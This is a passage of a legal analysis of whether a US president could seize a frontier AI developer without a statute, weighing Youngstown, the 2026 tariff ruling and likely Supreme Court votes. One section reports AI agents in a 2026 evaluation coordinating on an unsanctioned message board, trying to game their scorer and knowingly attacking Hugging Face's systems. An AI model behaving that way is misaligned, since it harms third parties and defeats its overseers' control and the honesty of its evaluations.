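The best argument for acting earlier is that AI could decide a conflict before it becomes violent. The Cairo Review describes a June 2026 essay by Anthropic on models that are getting closer to improving themselves without people. If they reach that point, a country with a small lead could use its models to build better ones and quickly widen that lead. Its rival might then be unable to protect its own computer networks or weapons. A president who had to wait for an armed attack would be able to act only once resistance was useless, which would defeat the purpose of Grier's rule about resisting force.

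This argument is serious because a constitution that lets a president answer a surprise attack should not be read to forbid the only defense that could work. But Grier was ruling on a war that had already begun, and he thought everyone could see it. Here a court would have to accept a forecast about technology, perhaps based on secret intelligence, and another that taking over this company would change the result. The Cairo Review doubts the second forecast in its discussion of China, warning that a nationalized laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind. The argument also has no obvious limit, because it could justify seizing chip factories and power stations, which affect the race too.

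Congress can also act quickly when it wants to. It declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and authorized force three days after the September 11 attacks. The 1933 banking crisis is closer to the present question because it was an economic emergency. On March 6, during a run on the banks, Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, relying on a doubtful reading of a 1917 statute. Congress met on March 9 and passed a banking law approving what he had done, and he signed it that evening.

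A president could answer that these were visible disasters, while an AI breakthrough might be secret and its meaning disputed, so Congress might take months to agree or might refuse. But Congress can hold closed sessions, and a refusal would mean that it had considered the danger and disagreed with the president. The argument for acting alone is strongest when the danger is hours away, for example if thieves are copying the weights and the company will not disconnect its servers. Officials could cut the connection and ask Congress for any further authority. Roosevelt kept the banks closed for three days before Congress voted, so his example would not easily justify months of control over an AI company.

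## Is a frontier AI developer different from a steel mill in law?

If government lawyers could not persuade a court that the race with China is a war, they might still argue that Youngstown was about steel and does not cover AI developers. Like steelmakers, AI developers control physical assets, including land, turbines and vast amounts of computing equipment, and jhallard thinks their resemblance to heavy industry is growing. But they also differ from steelmakers in ways that could matter to a judge deciding how far the 1952 ruling extends, and the differences help both sides.

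### Weights that a thief can copy

Truman feared a steel shortage, which would take weeks to develop. A thief who got into an AI developer's servers could copy the model weights in hours, and no American court could get them back from China. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that the leading American models are vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, which could quickly adapt stolen weights to its own purposes.

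The government's best distinction is probably that spying, unlike a strike, comes without warning. Frankfurter thought that strikes in basic industries give plenty of notice, so Truman could have gone to Congress. If a president had to wait for a vote before acting against spies, they might steal the developer's technology first.

Easy copying also makes a seizure harder to reverse. When the government gave back a steel mill, the owner got all of it back. If officials copied a developer's weights, they could return the company and keep a copy of the model. The owner would permanently lose control over who could use it, even if the seizure was short.

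### A product that may be dangerous

Nobody in 1952 thought that steel itself was a threat. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* (2023) distinguished Youngstown on the ground that the steel companies were making steel, "not developing a potential threat to the existence of the state". It claimed that the president has an inherent emergency power to intervene in AI companies unless Congress overrides the decision.

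It proposed a milder intervention than Truman's. The president would place nonvoting directors, paid by the government, on the boards of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. They could read every internal document about AI development and would have some say in whether projects were compatible with national security. The order would expire after a year unless the government renewed it. The New Republic described the plan as collecting intelligence, not taking property.

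That description fits reading documents, but the directors would also help curb what the companies could build. Black's objection that Truman was making policy without Congress would apply to that part of the plan. A president may not need inherent power for the rest. Later in 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on their training, safety tests and model weights (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). The New Republic also suggested that in a true emergency a president could ignore a Supreme Court ruling, as Lincoln defied Chief Justice Taney in 1861, but that would not help lawyers persuade the Court.

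### The break-in at Hugging Face

The danger is easier to demonstrate now than it was in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

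Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. By the afternoon of July 11, about 700 were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. Many of their runs ended on July 12, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day.

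A president's lawyer could fairly argue that an AI system, unlike a steel mill, can break into another company's systems. The owner's good intentions would not remove this danger, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect stronger security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

The incident is still weak support for a takeover. The agents attacked a private company, so the president's power to protect federal property would not have applied, although it would have if they had broken into a federal system. No foreign government directed them. The attack also ended without federal officials running OpenAI, and they probably could not have run it well. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand transcripts, but still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they considered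 often unreliable. An official who arrived on July 11 could have ordered a shutdown but would have struggled to do much more.

A president who wants to beat China would take over an AI company to build more powerful models sooner. The models' danger does not justify a takeover for that purpose, because the obvious remedy for a dangerous product is to stop it.

### No strike, and perhaps no statute

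Much of the evidence against Truman concerned labor law, especially Congress's 1947 vote against seizures in emergency strikes. That vote would matter much less if a president took over an AI developer, because the president would not be settling a labor dispute. This would help the president's case, since Burton, Clark and Frankfurter all relied on what Congress had decided about strikes.

It does not do away with Black's broader rule that a president may not make law by taking over an industry. Black and Vinson both thought the case concerned more than labor. In his dissent, Vinson wrote that it "made no difference" whether the stoppage came from a dispute over working conditions, wage controls or prices.

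The government could also point to a developer's classified work as a difference. Raul (2026), who signed a brief supporting Anthropic, notes in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* that the military relied on the company for missions in Venezuela and Iran, and that Hegseth called its technology "exquisite". But Truman's order also cited the Atomic Energy Commission's secret work, which needed steel. And the government can protect or remove its own files without deciding what a company sells to everyone else.

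Government lawyers would add that Congress has passed no law about stolen model weights or AI agents that escape control. If so, the case would fall into Jackson's second category, where a president has some room to act. But the government can already act quickly and forcefully under existing law. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out that the June export-control action kept Anthropic's two newest models offline for 18 days. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) argues that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend developers' main products with little warning. A president who had used such a power would struggle to argue that existing law is too slow.

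The Defense Production Act might go further. It lets a president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. Rozenshtein explains that presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War, and that courts might not let the government force a company to make a product it does not sell. Either reading of the act weakens a claim of inherent power, because a broad one makes inherent power unnecessary and a narrow one lets the owners argue that Congress set a limit.

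Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also raised the possibility of nationalization when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would require developers to hand over model weights on request or pay at least $1 million a day. The Department of Energy would develop options, "including potential nationalization", for use if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, and would send Congress a plan for federal oversight. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026.

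An unenacted bill is weaker evidence than the 1947 vote, because Congress did not consider and reject the bill. The president's lawyers could even cite it to show a gap in the law. The owners would reply that two senators who took the threat seriously wanted to give Congress the information it needed to decide, and did not assume a president could already take over a developer.

### Staff who can resign

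Truman's seizure kept the steelworkers at work, but seizing an AI developer could make its staff leave. jhallard explains that researchers can move to a rival at will because California lacks non-compete agreements, and that many of the most important researchers are already rich. Nobody has a reliable method for building a leading model, so much of a developer's value lies in what a few people know.

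In a thought experiment by jhallard, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's restrictions. Three or four key people leave within a month, probably starting with senior safety researchers. Later, classified work requires security clearances, which divide the remaining staff. Investors and customers lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. jhallard does not analyze the law, and assumes that a determined government will find a legal way to get what it wants.

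Some supporters of nationalization would accept staff departures. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) would pay staff like civil servants and let unhappy employees leave. They want models that serve the public instead of corporate profits. A public laboratory might achieve that without the most sought-after researchers, but losing them would be risky if the government's goal were to win an AI race.

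A president could not order the staff to stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude. Their right to leave does not make a seizure unlawful, since judges do not strike down a policy just for being unwise, but it matters when the government has to prove necessity. If officials claim that the country needs the company to stay ahead, a judge can ask whether the government would still have what it needs if staff left after the takeover. This objection may weaken with time, because a company that depended less on particular people would be easier to take over, and jhallard describes how better coding models already help developers build the next model faster.

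### Software and free speech

An AI developer may raise a free-speech problem that a steel mill does not, because its model produces text and the developer trains it to answer some requests and refuse others. Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have made of Anthropic. It could have asked for the same model without the contract's restrictions, or made the company retrain the model to remove restrictions built into it.

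Retraining raises the harder First Amendment questions. If choices about training are like an editor's choices, forcing a company to change them makes it express values it rejects. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some choices about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Rozenshtein considers the First Amendment question unsettled. He also compares retraining to the FBI's attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge denied the government's request, finding that it sought a power Congress had chosen not to give it.

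After a takeover, the government could argue that the model's output is now the government's own speech, so nobody is forcing the owners to say anything. The owners would answer that a president could say the same after seizing a newspaper. Their First Amendment claim would be strongest if the president seized the company to change the model's answers, and weakest if officials only guarded its servers. They would still have this claim if Congress had authorized the seizure, because Congress cannot authorize a violation of the First Amendment.

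### The bill and the end date

Bloomberg Law described Anthropic as a $380 billion company in February 2026, and by May its annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The government would owe less for temporary control than for buying the company, but a long seizure could cost many billions. The government might also have to fund the company's operations, since Fortune reports that AI companies are burning tens of billions of dollars a year, with Anthropic a partial exception.

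A president who seized an AI company would have to compensate its owners. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that taking half of AI companies' stock without compensation would violate the Fifth Amendment even if Congress voted for it. The size of the amount owed to owners also strengthens Douglas's argument that a taking needs approval from Congress, which has to raise the money.

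A promise of payment might not protect the owners either. According to the official report of the U.S. Supreme Court, Black thought that the damage from seizing a working business could be "difficult, if not incapable, of measurement". The damage to an AI developer would be even harder to measure, because companies can gain or lose the lead within weeks. A judge would therefore have a good reason to order the company's return at once instead of leaving the owners to sue for money later.

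A seizure justified by the AI race with China would also have no clear end. In 1952, a settlement between the companies and the union would have removed the reason for holding the mills, but China could keep developing better models indefinitely.

Jackson objected in his concurrence that nobody knew "on what contingency" government possession of the mills would end. He also wrote that Germany's constitution after the First World War let its president suspend individual rights temporarily in an emergency. German governments used the power more than 250 times in 13 years, before Hitler persuaded the president to suspend the rights for good. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them. The New Republic's one-year limit would not meet that condition, because the executive branch could renew its own order.

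### Security without a takeover

Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, warned in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" AI developers, Fortune reported. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both government control and ownership.

Others want the government to protect these companies, which it can do without owning or running them. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the government should treat the companies' security as its own responsibility rather than leave it to their business judgment. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that the National Security Agency offer voluntary threat detection to developers and to the data centers that hold their model weights. If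 the agency can help guard a data center with the owner's consent, the government will find it harder to show that it must seize the company.

### Seventy-two hours, or the length of the race

Two hypothetical orders show how much depends on what officials do. In both, the United States is at peace, and the company trains one of the world's best models and does some classified work for the Pentagon.

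In the first case, intelligence officials see the company's weights leaving a data center for servers that Chinese spies control. The company's managers refuse to disconnect the data center because that would cut off their customers. The president orders officials to cut the outside connections, guard the building and remove the intruders. The order forbids the officials to copy the weights or run the model. It expires after 72 hours, and the president informs Congress the same day he issues it.

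In the second case, there is no theft, but the president decides that China is catching up and puts the company under the Secretary of Commerce until the race is over. The secretary decides who may use the models, moves computing power from customers to training, and orders the staff to remove restrictions on military use.

The protective power gives the first president a plausible argument. Classified files are federal property, and officials probably could not protect them without disconnecting the network the spies had entered. If the company held nothing federal, the president would only be protecting private property from a crime, and would do better to rely on criminal law and a warrant. In the second case, nobody is interfering with federal property, so the president could argue only that national defense depends on the company, as it also depended on steel.

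The rules for emergency requisition, which let an officer take property to keep it from an enemy, also support the short order. The danger is immediate, the taking is brief, and the government could afford to pay for three days of lost business. But China is not legally an enemy in peacetime, so a judge would have to extend the rule beyond war. The judge might, because necessity can excuse a trespass in ordinary life. The order would still fail if the managers had been willing to disconnect the servers themselves.

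The takeover fails almost every part of that test because the danger is only predicted, the seizure could last for years, and the armed forces could buy comparable models from other American developers. jhallard describes these developers as overtaking one another within weeks or even days.

Vinson's argument separates the 72-hour order from Truman's seizure most clearly. The 72-hour order fits his comparison with a judicial stay better, since the owners keep their company and only the intruders permanently lose access. It also protects a program that Congress enacted, because a theft would defeat the export controls on AI technology. The order resembles the short, automatically expiring seizure that Frankfurter declined to consider in 1952.

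Truman kept the mills making steel, but the second president would change what the company builds, whom it serves and how its models behave, while Congress had years to vote. Vinson saw no danger of dictatorship in a president who acted "only to save the situation until Congress could act", but even he would have struggled to describe this takeover that way.

The first president could lose the advantage of a short order by renewing it. After several renewals, Congress would have had time to act, and the order would start to resemble Truman's. The president could also lose the advantage within the 72 hours if officials ignored the ban and copied the weights for safekeeping, because they would still have the model the second president wanted after they left. A judge reviewing even a three-day seizure would have to ask what officials had taken, and might need to order them to delete it.

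## How would the present Supreme Court rule on a seizure without a statute?

If a president put an AI developer under federal management until the race with China was over, the present Supreme Court would probably rule against him. None of the justices has decided a case about the seizure of a company, so any prediction has to rely on what they have written about other presidential powers. Their opinions in the February 2026 tariff case are the most useful evidence.

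### The nine justices

The nine justices listed in Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* still appear to be serving in December 2026: Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito, Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan, Neil Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh, Amy Coney Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Alito said in August that he would stay for another term, according to ABC News' *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court* (2026). After Democrats won the Senate in November, he told people close to him that he did not intend to retire immediately, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Alito Will Not Retire From Supreme Court Immediately* (2026).

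Trump appointed Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett, and two of the three voted against him on tariffs. *Takeaways from Supreme Court term* (Sherman and Whitehurst, 2026) reports that in the same term he also lost on birthright citizenship and on his attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, though according to its headline the term enhanced his power overall.

### The tariff case

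In 2025 Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, including at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners and, for a time, 145 percent on most Chinese goods. The act lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. The Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the act does not authorize tariffs. Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the main parts of Roberts's opinion. Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

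The government relied entirely on the statute. It conceded, "as it must" in Roberts's words, that a president has no inherent authority to impose tariffs in peacetime. It did not rely on war powers either. Roberts remarked that the United States "is not at war with every nation in the world," and Gorsuch noted that Trump did not claim to be at war with any of the countries he had targeted. A president's lawyer could point out that Roberts's remark leaves room for a war with one nation, but the government did not describe even its economic conflict with China as a war, though it had put very high tariffs on Chinese goods.

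The government also cited old cases in which the Court had let presidents collect duties during armed conflicts, and argued that Congress had written that wartime power into the emergency statute. Roberts answered that those cases did not apply, because everyone agreed that a president has no inherent power to collect duties in peacetime. The Court left open what the cases mean for a president's inherent power in wartime.

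In a part of the opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined, Roberts rejected the argument that judges should read emergency statutes broadly. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and added that dozens of emergencies declared under this act were still in effect, the oldest from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. Roberts was applying the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the government uses a power of great economic and political importance. If a president seized an AI company and cited the Defense Production Act as a backup, these three justices would want clear words in that act allowing the seizure.

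### What Gorsuch and Kagan wrote

Gorsuch wrote separately to defend the doctrine, but he accepted that it does not apply when a president uses only inherent powers under Article II. He also thought it might apply less strictly where the president and Congress have overlapping authority, as they do over the armed forces. A president could avoid the doctrine by claiming inherent power, but would then have to prove that the power exists.

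Gorsuch would probably be hard to persuade. He warned that once a president gains a power, Congress may find it "almost impossible" to take back, because the president can veto the attempt. The government had acknowledged that its reading would give later presidents the same freedom, and Gorsuch imagined a later president using it to put tariffs on gasoline-powered cars to fight climate change. Robert Jackson had raised a similar concern when he asked Truman's lawyer about seizing producers of other commodities.

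One of Gorsuch's historical examples, Entick v. Carrington (1765), involved a seizure. A British minister had issued a warrant to seize a writer's papers during an investigation for seditious libel. Lord Camden held the seizure unlawful because no legal authority clearly supported it. Model weights, like papers, matter mostly for the information they contain.

Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough to decide the case. She added that "needless to say, without statutory authority, the President's tariffs cannot stand." Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately about a difference between two statutes that would matter more in a seizure case. In 1941 Congress let the president take ownership of foreign property and use it for the country's benefit. It left that power out of the 1977 emergency act, which she read as granting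 a power to freeze or control transactions in foreign property. If Congress withheld the power to take foreign property in a peacetime emergency, it is difficult to argue that Congress silently accepted a power to take American property.

### What the dissenters wrote

The three dissenters read the statute more broadly, but they did not claim that a president could impose these tariffs without a statute. Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, placed the case in Robert Jackson's first category and noted that Trump had not asserted a power to impose such tariffs in a peacetime emergency without Congress or against it.

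Kavanaugh found inherent power in wartime. He wrote that presidents could forbid trade with an enemy long before Congress passed a law about it, and so could allow it on condition of payment. His examples included Polk's duties in Mexican ports and a fee that Lincoln charged on limited trade with the Confederacy. These examples would help a president who wanted to stop an AI company from doing business with China during a war. They would be less useful for taking over the company, since they concerned trade with an enemy or in occupied territory.

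Thomas's dissent contains the most unexpected help for a company's owners. He argued that Congress could freely hand its tariff power to the president because importing is a privilege. But he argued that Congress cannot delegate what he called core legislative power, the power to make rules under which the government may deprive people of life, liberty or property. He cited a 1611 English decision that the king could not forbid new buildings in London by proclamation, and wrote that the government cannot take away such rights under "a rule (or a will) not enacted by the legislature." An order taking control of a company looks much more like the king's proclamation than like a tariff.

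But Thomas also described foreign affairs as largely separate from lawmaking, and in a footnote he went further than the government had. After the Mexican War, American officials kept collecting import duties in California before Congress had extended the customs laws there. The Supreme Court upheld the duties, and Thomas thought it had "even suggested" that presidents have some inherent power over duties in peacetime, though he admitted that the old opinion was "somewhat opaque". Government lawyers might build on the footnote, but they would have to persuade him that owning an American company is a privilege like importing.

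### Why tariffs are not seizures

The government conceded the question of inherent power, so no justice had to decide it. In a seizure case without a statute, the government could not make the same concession and still win. The parties would fully argue the Commander-in-Chief Clause, the history of seizures and the danger from China. Some justices might then be more receptive than their tariff opinions suggest.

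The tariff case also concerned taxation, a power that the Constitution assigns to Congress and that Americans had fought a revolution over. Roberts relied heavily on that history. Congress's control over private industry comes from several less specific powers, and some of them, such as the power to supply the army, are closely related to the president's power to command it. A president's lawyer could therefore argue that a seizure for military purposes, unlike a tariff, involves overlapping powers of Congress and the president.

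Youngstown weakens that argument because the Court dealt with those overlapping powers there, during an actual war. The present justices have shown no sign of wanting to overrule it. Roberts cited it approvingly in Trump v. United States (2024), which gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. He wrote that if a president acts with "authority without law," "the courts may say so," and gave Truman's seizure of the steel mills as an example. Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined that part of the opinion. The same decision would make it very hard to prosecute a president for ordering an unlawful seizure, so the owners' lawsuit would be the main legal check.

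### The hostage agreement and the travel ban

The best modern precedent for a president who lacks a statute is Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981). To free the American hostages in Iran, the United States agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. President Reagan then suspended the lawsuits. The engineering company Dames & Moore said it was owed more than $3 million for work on a planned Iranian nuclear plant, and it challenged the arrangement.

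Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, found that no statute specifically authorized Reagan to suspend the claims. He upheld the suspension anyway, because presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments and Congress had accepted the practice, even creating a procedure in 1949 for distributing money from such settlements. Rehnquist treated related statutes as a sign that Congress approved of presidents acting in this field, whereas Frankfurter had treated related statutes as limits in 1952. A president who seized an AI company would want the justices to follow Rehnquist and read the Defense Production Act as evidence that Congress expects presidents to direct industry in an emergency.

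The government would have difficulty defending a seizure with Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981), because there is no comparable practice of taking over companies in peacetime. The claimants in that case could also still pursue their money before a tribunal. Rehnquist stressed that his decision was narrow, and in 2026 Roberts quoted several of his warnings to argue that the dissenters should not have relied on it. Gorsuch described the 1981 decision as resting partly on an independent presidential power to settle claims by agreement with foreign governments, but declined to say whether the Court had been right about that.

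Government lawyers would cite Trump v. Hawaii (2018) on national security. Roberts, writing for five justices, upheld Trump's restrictions on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries. The challengers argued that the restrictions would do little for security, but Roberts thought judges should not closely examine a president's reasons in this area. Of the justices still on the Court, Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch joined him, while Sotomayor and Kagan dissented.

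A president could expect similar deference to a finding that China was about to overtake the United States in AI. But the immigration law in the Hawaii case let the president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners he found harmful to the national interest, and Roberts wrote that it "exudes deference" in every clause. No such law would authorize the seizure, so even if the Court accepted the president's judgment about the danger, it would still have to decide whether he could take an American's property because of it.

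### How the votes might fall

The middle column of this table gives positions the justices have written or joined. The last column is inference and assumes a long peacetime takeover with no theft or attack under way.

| Justice | Position on presidential power | Likely vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor, Kagan, Ketanji Brown Jackson | Tariffs without statutory authority "cannot stand" | Against the seizure |
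| Gorsuch | Congress alone makes federal law, though some presidential powers overlap with its own | Against |
| Roberts, Barrett | An emergency does not excuse a president from showing clear authority for a power that belongs to Congress | Against |
| Thomas | Only a legislature may make rules for taking property, but presidents have broad powers in war and foreign affairs | Probably against |
| Kavanaugh | Presidents have some inherent power over trade in wartime | Probably against |
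| Alito | Joined Kavanaugh on tariffs, and treats the power to protect federal property as real | Least certain |

Six votes against the president seem fairly certain, and a unanimous decision is possible. The votes of Roberts and Barrett are less certain than those of Kagan's group, because Roberts has deferred to presidents on security and Barrett has written less about inherent presidential power.

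The result would be much harder to predict if American forces were already fighting China, or if the order lasted only long enough to stop a theft. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would then have more to rely on. Gorsuch, who left the protective power undecided in Trump v. Illinois, might see the President's and Congress's powers as overlapping.

### Who could sue, and where

The seized company would be the obvious plaintiff, and it would sue the official running it, as the steel companies sued Secretary Sawyer. Federal courts have long been able to order officials to stop acting unlawfully, even if no statute specifically authorizes the lawsuit. In 2025 the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people who have not sued, but that limit would not affect a company asking for its own property back.

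The government might try to prevent the lawsuit by telling the managers it installed not to file one. In 1952 the steel companies' boards remained free to sue. If officials displaced an AI company's board, the directors could still argue that they lawfully held their positions, and shareholders could ask to sue on the company's behalf. When the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, a statute transferred the shareholders' rights to the federal agency in charge. A president acting on inherent power would have no such statute. Customers and investors might also sue, but a judge would be more likely to question whether they could claim a right to the company's return.

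The choice of court can delay a challenge to a seizure. The two small businesses in *Learning Resources* won an injunction in a federal district court in Washington, but the Supreme Court later ordered their case dismissed because only the Court of International Trade could hear it. The Supreme Court still struck down the tariffs because five other businesses and twelve states had sued in the Court of International Trade. A district court should be able to hear a challenge to a seizure order that relies only on the Constitution. If the order also cited a procurement or export law with its own rules on judicial review, the company might have to file in two courts, as Anthropic did in March.

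### How fast could a court act?

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before the government has answered. Judges may hesitate when the government says national security is at stake, and two declined to stop Truman's seizure of the steel mills within the first day. Judge Pine ruled three weeks after that seizure, and Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 17 days after it sued.

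A company with a strong legal argument could still be denied a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues. The company would have to show that it was likely to win and likely to suffer harm that money could not repair, and the judge would also weigh the harm to each side and to the public. In Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), environmental groups had won limits on the navy's use of sonar, which they said was injuring whales. Roberts, writing for the Court, lifted the disputed limits without deciding whether the navy had broken the law, because the public interest in training sailors outweighed the possible harm. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly when it refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April.

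The government would immediately appeal any order against it, and a higher court could suspend the order within a day, as one did in 1952. The justices can reach a final decision quickly. They decided the steel case 55 days after the seizure, and the Iranian claims case eight days after hearing argument. But in the tariff case, Trump announced the worldwide tariffs in April 2025, and importers kept paying them until the Court ruled the following February. If a seizure lasted that long, an AI developer's best model could be out of date before its owners got the company back.

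### Would judges review the emergency?

In the tariff case, the government argued that courts may not review a president's declaration of emergency. Roberts noted that, on that view, Congress could end an emergency over the president's objection only with enough votes to override a veto. The Court did not decide the question, because it could rule against Trump even if both emergencies were real.

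The Court could do the same in a seizure case, much as the majority did in 1952, which would suit judges who do not want to assess secret intelligence about Chinese laboratories. But if the president claimed a narrow power to act in an immediate crisis, the judges would need to examine the facts, because the order's legality would depend on how urgent the danger was. The government could show the evidence to a judge in private. If it refused, the judge would have to decide whether to trust an official's sworn statement, and after Trump v. Hawaii many judges would trust it.

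Kavanaugh gave a political answer to the fear of unlimited emergencies, arguing that Congress can restrain a president by refusing to approve money, which either house can do without overriding a veto. That could eventually end a takeover that needed billions of dollars for staff and computing power, but it would come too late to stop officials from copying the weights.

### Once officials have copied the weights

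If the government loses a tariff case, it can refund the money, though Kavanaugh expected even that to be a "mess". A judge who ruled for an AI company could return its buildings, servers and accounts. The judge could also order officials to delete their copies of the company's model weights, forbid them to use any model they had built from those copies, and require a sworn list of everyone who had received a copy. An independent expert could check the government's records.

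None of this would prove that every copy was gone. Copies might remain on classified networks that the company's experts could not inspect, or with contractors and allied governments. If officials had used the model to train another, they might dispute whether the new one had to be deleted too. The military may also have a lawful copy under an earlier contract, as it did with Claude, so the judge would have to distinguish that copy from the ones officials took.

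Money would be a poor remedy for the owners. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by the Fifth Amendment, and model weights that a company keeps confidential would probably qualify. But the owners would still face the doubts Justice Black raised in 1952 about whether losses from a seizure could be measured and recovered.

The company's lawyers should therefore ask on the first day for an order against copying the model's weights, even if they cannot yet get the company back. The Supreme Court's May 1952 order on the steelworkers' wages is a precedent for such a partial restraint. A judge who was reluctant to remove federal guards from a data center might still forbid them to copy the weights or alter the model until the case was decided. If the president's stated purpose was to keep the weights from China, government lawyers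 would struggle to explain why officials needed their own copy.
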